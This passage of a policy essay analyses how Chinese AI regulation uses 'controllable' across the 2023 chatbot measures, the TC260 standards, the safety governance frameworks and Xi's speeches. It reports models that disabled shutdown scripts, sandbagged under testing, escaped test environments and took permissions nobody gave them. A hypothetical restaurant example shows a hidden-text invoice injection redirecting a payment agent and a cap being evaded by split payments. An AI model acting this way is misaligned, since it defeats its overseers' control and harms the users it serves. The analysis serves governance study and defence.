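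The dates are a problem for this second account, at least for 2017. The EU guidelines came out in April 2019, in time to influence the Chinese principles but not the plan. The Asilomar list was early enough and includes a principle on human control, but it does not contain the three-part formula. In control engineering, a system is "controllable" if some set of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. Nobody on the committee seems to have meant anything that exact, and there is little sign that the term came directly from that field.

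*Kekong* is also an ordinary word. Chinese officials call a risk "controllable" much as English speakers say a situation is under control. The 2017 wording may not have come from any particular source, especially where it concerns the development of AI in general.

No drafter's account settles the matter, but the carry-over account better explains the wording, and the ethics account explains most of its meaning. The State Council probably adopted a familiar official phrase in 2017, and the expert committee then defined it using ideas from AI research and ethics in 2019 and 2021. The tests for foreign suppliers were not carried over. If the drafters had also kept the old meaning, they would probably have called a chip or a software platform "controllable" at least once in the four texts, but they never did.

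## The generative AI rules of 2023 and 2024

Unlike the ethical norms of 2021, the rules that Chinese regulators wrote for chatbots in 2023 carry penalties. A company that breaks them and refuses to correct the violation can lose the right to offer its service. The CAC released a draft in April 2023, after the excitement over ChatGPT had led Chinese companies to rush to offer something similar, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*. On 10 July the CAC and six other agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

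The standards committee TC260 set out what compliance involves in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. Neither this document nor the 2023 rules contain the word "controllable". They still deal with the supply of chips and software, and briefly with AI that might escape human direction, but most of their requirements concern what a model may produce.

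### "Secure and trustworthy" chips

In Article 6 of the Measures, regulators encourage companies to adopt "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信, *anquan kexin*) chips, software, tools, computing power and data. They took the phrase from the Cybersecurity Law and did not define it. One English translation has "safe and reliable", while Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has "secure and trusted". "Safe and reliable" is an unfortunate choice because it resembles "secure and reliable", the label on the state purchasing lists, and Article 6 contains no instruction to buy from those lists.

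Article 6 only encourages companies to use secure chips, so a company that trains its chatbot on Nvidia chips does not violate it. The regulators probably hoped companies would use Chinese chips, since the same article encourages "independent innovation" in chips and algorithms, but it also encourages international cooperation. In the April draft (translated in Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), the regulators wanted companies to give priority to secure software, tools and computing resources, and did not mention chips. They added chips in the final version and removed the wording about priority.

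TC260 made part of this a requirement: providers have to assess the supply-chain security of their chips, software, tools and computing power, especially whether supply is continuous and stable. The committee added this clause after the October 2023 draft. Two of the organisations that helped write the document, Huawei's cloud company and Enflame, have an interest in selling Chinese AI chips, though many of the others were buyers.

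Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs its chatbot on 2,000 Nvidia chips and cannot buy more because of American export controls. If the company assesses its supply honestly, it will find that the supply is neither continuous nor stable. It will still have met the requirement, because TC260 set no minimum result and no duty to change suppliers. The regulator gets a written account of the company's dependence on Nvidia.

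TC260 also recommends chips that support secure boot, a chain of checks that runs when a machine starts. The chip verifies a digital signature on the first piece of software before loading it, that software verifies the next piece, and so on. If someone has altered a piece, the machine does not load it. The Chinese text uses 应 ("shall") for assessing supply and 宜 ("should") for secure boot, and failing a "should" item does not affect a provider's overall result.

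Secure boot does not depend on where a chip comes from, and it protects well against outsiders who tamper with the software. It protects much less against the manufacturer, because whoever holds the signing key decides which software the chip will accept. A foreign company with the key could still sign an update that its customer did not want. TC260 does not ask who holds the key, which a Chinese official worried about such a company would need to know.

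Another clause probably affected foreign technology more. It required providers building on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) to use one registered with the Chinese authorities. This ruled out any foreign model whose developer had not registered it, although the clause did not mention nationality.

### What a model may produce

Article 4 bans outputs that incite people to overthrow the socialist system, harm the country's image, undermine social stability or spread false and harmful information, among other things. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment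 and register their algorithms.

TC260 divided the banned and unwanted content into 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are commercial offences or violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive settings such as medicine.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a provider must sample it, and if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" the provider may not collect it. The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then tests the whole collection and the finished model:

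| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked against keywords | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
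| The model's answers, checked by a classifier | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot that refused every question about politics could pass the first refusal test but not the second. The second test's questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, and the model has to give acceptable answers. So the state wants influence over what a chatbot says about politics as well as which questions it refuses.

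These are much more exact than the requirements on chips, but each pass mark is an average over many risks, so a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The smallest recommended question banks contain 2,000 general test questions, including 50 on incitement to overthrow the state, and 500 questions the model should refuse, including 20 on the same subject. If a provider used banks of this size and its model got every question on overthrowing the state wrong and all the others right, the model would on average score 97.5% on acceptable answers and 96% on refusals in random samples, and pass both tests.

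The provider writes its own test questions and may run the tests itself, but three senior people must sign the report, or fewer if one person holds several posts. Regulators can later inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. The numerical requirements therefore work best as a minimum standard of preparation, backed by the threat of inspection.

This is a third sense of control, in which the state controls content, as in the "manageable and controllable" networks that the State Council called for in 2012. A chatbot that runs on Chinese chips and that its staff can switch off at any moment can still fail because of its content, while one that runs on American chips could pass if it has good filters.

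Content control and system control share some tools. A company that can train a model to refuse 95% of questions about subversion can use similar methods to make it refuse questions about nerve gas. The company learns something about directing its model's responses to typed requests, but not whether software that can send emails and move money will stop when told to.

### Models that act on their own

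TC260-003 has one sentence on long-term AI risks. Under it, providers shall pay close attention to these risks and be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and they should also watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the sentence among its examples of Chinese concern about the long-term dangers of advanced AI.

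The sentence is fair evidence that the drafters knew of these dangers, which are close to what researchers call loss of control. But it hardly shows that they regulated them, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could ignore the sentence and still report meeting every requirement.

The other provisions on system behaviour lack detail. Providers whose services are used in automatic control or critical infrastructure must have protective measures that suit the risk, but TC260 does not describe these measures. Providers must also employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. The listed duties of these staff include tracking national policy and analysing complaints, but not stopping a model that behaves unexpectedly.

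There are decent reasons for a 2023 chatbot rule to leave this out. A typical chatbot of that year produced text only in response to a user. It could do harm mainly when someone believed the text or acted on it, and the provider could stop it by withholding the next answer. Officials saw chatbots in the same way. In an official question-and-answer text on the Measures, they listed the problems that had appeared as false information, misuse of personal data, data security and bias, although they also cited a Politburo meeting that had discussed artificial general intelligence.

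The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. If a laboratory built a model that could copy itself to other computers, the danger would begin before the public had access to the model, and therefore before the Measures applied.

By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that use other software to carry out tasks, and regulators had begun to write separate rules for them. The CAC and two other agencies issued a policy document on agents on 8 May, according to Ma (2026). Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* also reports eight national guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. On 1 July, TC260 issued advice for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026).

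At the end of that month, TC260 asked for comments on a draft standard for interactions between agents, which covers identity checks and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). Access control is a form of system control, because an agent without access to the payroll cannot change anyone's salary, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will obey an order to stop. A stricter rule may follow, because the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists basic security requirements for agents first among 29 planned mandatory standards.

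### What the 2025 standard kept and dropped

For chatbots, a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now includes most of TC260-003. It took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). An earlier version went out for comment in May 2024 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024), so readers can see roughly when each dropped clause disappeared.

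| Clause | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | Final standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess continuity and stability of supply | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefer chips with secure boot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use only registered foundation models from third parties | Yes | No | No |
| Be cautious with AI that may deceive or copy itself | Yes | No | No |

The drafters kept all 31 content risks and the pass marks, although several of the marks are now in an appendix of reference methods. They also extended some of the content rules. The test questions should now cover every language and medium that a service supports. A model that runs on a user's phone must keep safety logs and have a keyword filter, which the provider must update whenever the phone is online.

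The addition most relevant to system behaviour is a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. These inspections are useful whether the concern is a foreign developer or a faulty model. The reference method is to review the provider's technical plans and records, so an assessor could approve the inspections without repeating any of them.

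It is unclear why the supply clause was dropped. Hardware standards are a more natural place for it, and two appeared in 2025. One is a framework for AI computing platforms, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025) dates to August. The other is the Cyber Security Association of China's specification for AI chips in data centres. The government also had stronger ways to promote Chinese chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes purchasing mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steers state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. A requirement to write an assessment with no pass mark would have added little to these measures.

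On the four questions, the original rules of 2023 and 2024 give a different answer for each kind of control:

| | Supply | Content | System behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is to be controlled? | Chips, software, tools and computing power | Training data and outputs | AI that may deceive, copy or modify itself |
| By whom? | The provider | The provider, under state supervision | The provider |
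| Against what? | Interrupted supply and tampering | Content that is illegal, politically unacceptable, discriminatory or harmful to others | "Long-term risks" |
| How is it checked? | A written assessment with no pass mark | Sampling, pass marks, registration and inspections | No check |

### Does *anquan* mean social order?

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that in Chinese AI policy *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". If they are right, the word mainly means content control, and foreign governments that discuss "AI safety" with China mean something different by the term than China does.

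They collected official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. They name a few, including the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but do not list them all. A program split the texts into words and fixed phrases and moved a window of 15 such units along each text. Guo and Zhang then counted how often two words fell inside the same window, and scored each pair like this:

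NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they appear only together. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American texts. The closest neighbour of *anquan* in the Chinese texts was 稳定 (*wending*), "stability". Guo and Zhang had predicted the Chinese result, which counts in their favour.

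Their published counts give a less tidy picture. The last two columns here are simple divisions of those counts.

| Texts | Closest neighbour | Score | Neighbour's windows that include "safety" or *anquan* | "Safety" or *anquan* windows that include the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 73% | 44% |
| US | Robustness | 0.383 | 93% | 5% |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 95% | 6% |

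"Stability" nearly always appears near *anquan*, but about 94% of the windows with *anquan* do not contain "stability", which would be strange if the two words were synonyms. Their frequent co-occurrence is also less striking than it looks, because *anquan* appears in 37% of the roughly 6,200 Chinese windows implied by the scores.

The numbers are also small. A word that occurs once normally falls into 15 overlapping windows. "Stability" is in 135 windows, so it occurs about nine times across all the Chinese texts. "Robustness" is in 15 windows of the American texts, so the contrast with the United States seems to rest on a single use of the word.

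Even nine clear cases would help only if "stability" meant social stability, and often it doesn't. The word, *wending*, occurs five times in the Interim Measures and TC260-003. Two uses are in lists of banned content and refer to society. Two refer to keeping a service running, including Article 13, which requires "safe, stable, and sustained services", and the fifth refers to the supply of chips and software. A program that counts neighbouring words would score Article 13, where *anquan* and *wending* are side by side, the same way as a sentence about unrest.

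A simple way to check whether two terms are synonyms is to substitute one for the other. TC260 writes of "supply chain *anquan*" and "data *anquan*", and neither phrase makes sense with "social order" in place of *anquan*. *Anquan* is a broad word that includes political security, and Chinese regulators put political content first in their list of risks. Guo and Zhang are right about that much, but the list is better evidence for it than the network. Reading the nine or so passages that contain "stability" would also have been a better test, and would have taken less than an hour.

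## The AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026

When TC260 circulated its draft chatbot standard in May 2024, it left out the earlier sentence about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. It returned to the subject that September in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general guide to AI risks and how to address them. The committee has written a new version every September since, under the guidance of the CAC. Each version covers both the danger that a foreign government cuts off chips and software and the danger that AI escapes human control. TC260 treats these dangers separately, and the latest version uses "controllable" when discussing the danger of AI escaping human control.

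### Three versions in three years

Version 1.0 of the framework came out on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it to carry out China's 2023 proposal for international AI rules, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the English text circulated by the European standards project SESEC. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted the framework's "substantial treatment" of risks from the most advanced AI.

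Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), TC260 turned a static list of risks into guidance for the whole life of an AI system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, reports that the committee also said more about jobs and about criminals who adapt open-source models.

The committee released version 3.0 in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week (official notice in 新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Most of the new material concerns AI agents and "embodied" AI such as robots.

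TC260 now sorts risks into three classes: inherent, application and derivative. In a hospital, for example, a model that makes up a drug dose is an inherent risk, because the fault is in the technology. Criminals' use of the same model to forge prescriptions is an application risk. If hospitals stop training junior doctors because the model does their work, the wider effect on society is a derivative risk.

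### "Secure and controllable" in version 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names "ensuring secure and controllable" AI (确保安全可控) as a guiding principle, alongside greater awareness of risk. It does not define the phrase, and TC260's own 2018 definition covers only the protection of users from their suppliers.

The rest of the preface is mostly about what AI itself has begun to do. TC260 describes AI moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", cyberattacks becoming more automated, and dangers spreading from networks into the physical world. It then warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, because models can help to improve models. It says people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. A country that made its own chips would still face this problem, perhaps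 sooner.

TC260 uses the word more precisely in a box on unintended behaviour. It cites industry reports of models that were ordered to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems to get a better score. TC260 probably had in mind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

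The committee writes that such behaviour creates new challenges for the "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" (操作可控性、可中断性) of AI, and for the effectiveness of safety tests. Here "controllable" almost certainly means that people can direct and stop the machine. The guiding principle in the preface is broader, since it applies to a document that also covers supply, but this passage is the clearest use of the system reading in any official text so far.

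Elsewhere, TC260 uses "controllable" more loosely. It wants regulators to set up "controllable" sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under supervision. The word here seems to mean only that a failed experiment should not do much harm.

### Two risks through three versions

This table's wording on loss of control for the first two versions comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

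| Version | Interrupted supply | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | An inherent risk: certain countries may block supplies of chips, software and tools | An application risk, under ethics: future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Still an inherent risk | A derivative risk: the same scenario, but a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first |
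| 3.0, September 2026 | Still an inherent risk, now under computing facilities; "services" joins the list of things that others might cut off | Still a derivative risk, but related behaviour now also appears among the inherent and application risks |

The passage on supply barely changed between versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework. In it, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously block the global supply chain. In version 1.0, TC260 first observed that the AI industry depends on a worldwide division of labour, but it had removed that observation by version 3.0.

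It is a little odd to call a US chip ban an inherent risk, because a model already running on the banned chip will give the same answers as before. The ban affects whether the model's owner can repair the machines or train a better model. By listing the ban with software bugs and hidden backdoors, TC260 treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a defect in the technology, much as the CBRC did with bank equipment.

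The committee's response to this risk was milder than the accusation. In version 1.0 it recommended sharing knowledge, releasing technology as open source, developing chips and software jointly, and using a wider range of suppliers, but it did not tell anyone to buy Chinese products. In version 3.0 it calls for stronger management of supply chains and open-source software, according to Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A fuller Chinese text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), adds that TC260 now sets out forbidden conduct in downloading and using open-source models, so the committee's concerns include the technology Chinese companies bring in as well as possible supply cutoffs.

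The treatment of loss of control changed much more. In 2024 and 2025, TC260 described it as something that might one day happen with an AI that had become self-aware. In 2026, it described behavior that had already occurred and did not involve self-awareness. Models that deceive testers, refuse users' instructions or take permissions nobody gave them are now in the same list as models that make up facts, which treats these behaviors as faults a developer should find and fix. Agents that launch a cyberattack during a legitimate task have a separate entry among the application risks.

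In version 1.0, the closest thing to a countermeasure against loss of control was a recommendation that AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, have effective emergency controls. TC260 added the principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) in version 2.0 and expanded it in version 3.0.

### What the principle asks for

According to The Straits Times, a 2025 expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". The 2026 wording begins with more immediate risks. TC260 asks for better prevention of "prominent risks such as agents' behaviour going out of control" and for international agreement on how to deal with them. It also calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The last clause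 requires that AI always remain under human control. This repeats the 2021 ethical norms almost word for word, and Xi said the same in July 2026.

The two halves of the principle cover different dangers, misuse and loss of control. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails still controls it, so preventing loss of control would not stop the fraud. An accountant whose agent deletes the company's records has lost control of it, though nobody misused it. Developers can sometimes use the same safeguard against both dangers, such as a limit on what an agent can access, but they need different tests to find out whether it works against each.

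In 2021 the expert committee did not make clear which humans should be in control. TC260 is somewhat clearer, since it calls for separate duties for developers, service providers and users. It also complains about closed models, which a company runs on its own servers without letting anyone else see inside. The company designs the safety mechanisms alone, outsiders have trouble auditing them, and users cannot adjust them. Anyone can adjust an open model, so anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The complaint about closed models recalls the right to product control in the 2018 standard, with the model's maker as the supplier.

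### An assistant that pays the bills

TC260 devotes an appendix of 3.0, nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, to a risk management framework for agents. The body of the document lists four places where an agent can go wrong: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory.

A hypothetical restaurant owner in Chengdu has an AI assistant that can read her email and send money from her business account. At the end of each month she tells it to pay her suppliers, who have sent about 40 invoices. The controls in the last column are illustrative and are not quoted from TC260.

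| Step | What the assistant does | What TC260 warns of | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Logs in to the bank | Stolen credentials, or more authority than the task needs | A separate login that can pay at most 5,000 yuan at a time |
| Planning | Reads the invoices and decides what to pay | Misunderstood instructions, or an outsider who changes the goal | A list for the owner to see before any money moves |
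| Tools | Sends orders to the bank's payment service | A tampered tool, or false replies from it | A check of each reply against the account balance |
| Memory | Saves the suppliers' account numbers | False or planted memories | The owner's approval for any new account number |

A thief sends an invoice in the name of her vegetable supplier. It gives a new bank account for the supplier in white text on a white background, which the assistant can read but she cannot see. Without the controls, the assistant pays the thief and saves the account number, so it pays the thief again next month even though the false invoice is gone.

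The agent guidelines that the CAC and its partner agencies issued in May 2026 cover exactly this sort of software. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, translates their subject as the "standardized application and innovative development" of AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. For the restaurant, the four verbs would work out roughly like this:

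1. Discover. Monitoring software notices that a familiar supplier has an unfamiliar account number.
2. Intervene. It holds that payment and asks the owner, while the others go ahead.
3. Block. If several payments look wrong, the bank stops accepting orders from the assistant's login.
4. Recover. The owner asks the bank to return any money already sent and deletes the thief's number from the assistant's memory.

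The assistant can send 40 payments a minute. At 5,000 yuan each, an attacker who controlled it completely could take 200,000 yuan before she finished reading the first alert. A daily cap of 20,000 yuan would cut the first day's loss to a tenth of that, but it would also delay legitimate payments. If her real bills came to 80,000 yuan, the assistant would need at least four days to pay them.

Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. For an agent that makes payments, this could mean that the user approves each one beforehand or can overrule the agent afterwards. The difference is large when the money may not be recoverable. But a user who has to approve 40 payments one by one will probably stop reading them by the tenth and approve the rest unchecked. Asking only about new account numbers and unusual sums would protect her better.

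Shutting the assistant down is harder than it sounds, as seen in the reports of disabled shutdown scripts. If the script is a file on her computer and the assistant can edit files there, it can edit the script meant to stop it. Having the bank refuse its login is a better way to stop it because the assistant has no access to the bank's settings. She also needs a record of what it has done. If she stops it after 23 payments and restarts it without that record, it may pay those 23 suppliers twice.

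At the national computing congress in October 2026, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described one such accident. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, but the agent tried it on the student's working machine and wiped all the data (李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*). Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer at the payments company Ant, said at the congress that agents are clever but naive and that ordinary language is too ambiguous to set the limits of control. For example, the instruction "pay the usual suppliers" is ambiguous in a way that a bank's rejection of any payment over 5,000 yuan is not.

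A speaker at the same congress proposed that an AI may plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools, but may not rewrite its ultimate goal, approve its own upgrades, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. These are good rules, but an agent could obey the last prohibition and still defeat its purpose. For example, the assistant could get around its payment limit by splitting a 6,200 yuan invoice into two payments of 3,100, each within its permission. Somebody has to anticipate this and also cap the total for each supplier.

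The industry has its own guidance for such software. AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, published a guide to OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets a model run commands, read files and operate a browser on someone's computer. One of its three principles is "controllable permissions" (权限可控), a phrase that does not refer to where the software was written.

### Which texts are binding

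The framework is voluntary, but Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies. A company that had an accident after ignoring it would have to explain why it had not followed the framework. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter *Geopolitechs*, makes a similar point about version 2.0. It says the CAC appears in no hurry to write more binding rules after those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

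| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Advisory |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Government policy, below a law or regulation in rank |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding, with penalties |
| Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026 | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Binding, but the new AI article adds no duties for developers |

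The agent guidelines are titled "Opinions", a type of document in which Chinese agencies set policy for officials and industry, usually without attaching penalties. Their main duty is also weak, because it only requires developers to improve. A developer whose software caught 40% of improper payments last year and catches 50% this year has improved, even though half of them still go through. The standards administration has planned a mandatory standard on agents, which could turn some of the guidelines' provisions into requirements that a product can fail.

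The government has been readier to use binding law for AI companions, on which the CAC and four other agencies issued rules in April. The rules tightened the protection of children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* gives a fuller account of the entry on the Cybersecurity Law. Neither the rules nor the law requires anyone to prove that an AI system will stop when told to.

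TC260 treats supply risk and loss of control differently. On supply, it sees the threat as a foreign government and says China should control its own chips, software, tools and services. The closest thing to a check is the certificate a product needs for the state purchasing lists. On loss of control, the threat is the software's own behaviour, sometimes after an attacker has manipulated it, and developers, providers and users should control models and agents. Officials describe checks that combine self-assessment by companies, verification by outside testers and spot checks by regulators.

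Those checks are still incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards was a gap that "urgently" needed filling. He said this three days after the release of 3.0, in a report meant to promote it.

### What developers and evaluators do

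A sceptic could argue that the evidence above shows only what officials worry about. Voluntary documents are easy to issue, and the Chinese government has shown with chatbots that it can set pass marks when it wants to. Evidence of what happens in practice supports much of this argument, at least for loss of control.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary. DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by then, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators pay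 more attention to content than to loss of control. If both are true, laboratories have little reason to test for risks that regulators do not ask about.

The response to OpenClaw was quicker and more practical. After warnings spread widely on Chinese social media, the national computer emergency team wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering the program from installation to removal. The industry alliance tested cloud providers' services, and had persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). These measures concern system control, and they reached people using the software. They address leaked passwords and excessive permissions more than a model that resists being stopped.

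Decisions about releasing models are mixed evidence of how cautious Chinese developers are. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer cannot recall them once other people have downloaded them, so a delay is a real precaution with a commercial cost. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) instead presents the same release as an example of Chinese laboratories pressing ahead and tuning open models for cyber tasks while some American ones slow down. Both accounts can be right, because Z.ai built the model but delayed releasing its weights over the risk of misuse.

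None of this shows that TC260's framework caused the delay. A company might hold back a dangerous model because it fears a scandal or because its own engineers are worried.

Some Chinese work also directly addresses loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests leading models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Other Chinese researchers have documented agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and then disguise what they did as legitimate. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, DeepSeek has worked on stopping agents from earning high scores without doing the task properly, and ByteDance has set up a new safety department. This is practical work, but a laboratory that finds a problem cannot oblige a developer to fix it.

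The test results are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its monitoring platform, which covers frontier models in general and not just Chinese ones, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Also in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times reported the case and noted that American models have done similar things.

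CAICT, a government research institute, has also tested models and invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In late 2025 it found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In its safety report from the same period, CAICT accepted that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That ranking explains the limited testing fairly well. The ranking predates the incidents of summer 2026, and less than a year after it, TC260 was writing about models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

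## Xi Jinping's AI speeches of 2025 and 2026

Xi speaks about AI less often and in less detail than TC260 writes about it, but his wording carries far more authority. In a speech to the Politburo on 25 April 2025, he used "controllable" in two different phrases, one about chips and software and the other about the risks of AI.

This was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and Xi spoke afterwards. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary, or readout, the next day. English versions appear in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) and in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

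| | On hardware and basic software | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统 | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 |
| CSET's English | An "autonomously controllable" system | "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" |
| CSIS's English | An "autonomous, controllable, and coordinated" system | "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence" |
| What Xi wanted officials to do | Concentrate on core technologies such as high-end chips | Write laws and ethical standards, and build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

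### Why the April readout is such good evidence

Xi used the phrase *zizhu kekong* for hardware and software just after admitting that China still had weaknesses in core technologies. In an editor's note to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of short comments by specialists, Graham Webster writes that the phrase clearly means "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference". Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, calls Xi's sentence a direct response to the threat Chinese leaders probably see of falling behind while the United States restricts their access to technology. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* translates the phrase as "self-controlled" and also takes it to mean independence from foreign suppliers.

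Xi used the three-part formula from the 2017 plan to discuss risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out that Chinese leaders had never before described AI's risks as "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in a document like this. The phrase listing monitoring, early warning and emergency response was also new, though the 2021 ethical norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan mentioned similar mechanisms.

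Document 27 of 2003 and the National Security Law of 2015 had already put "secure and controllable" near "independent and controllable", but they were about information technology in general. In April 2025 Xi applied both kinds of "controllable" to AI. In the account of the 2018 session, he used the word only about risk. In 2025 he also used it about supply, and there he added *zizhu* ("independent"). He would hardly have needed to if *kekong* ("controllable") alone already meant freedom from foreign suppliers, so the 2025 readout is better evidence of the word's meaning than the 2018 account.

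The policy instruments also differ. Xi wanted a concentrated national effort on chips and basic software, and in a separate paragraph he listed government procurement, tax policy and intellectual property among the ways to support AI. Neither passage mentions early warning or ethical standards. A ministry could do everything Xi asked for on chips without writing any rules about how AI systems behave.

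### "Always under human control"

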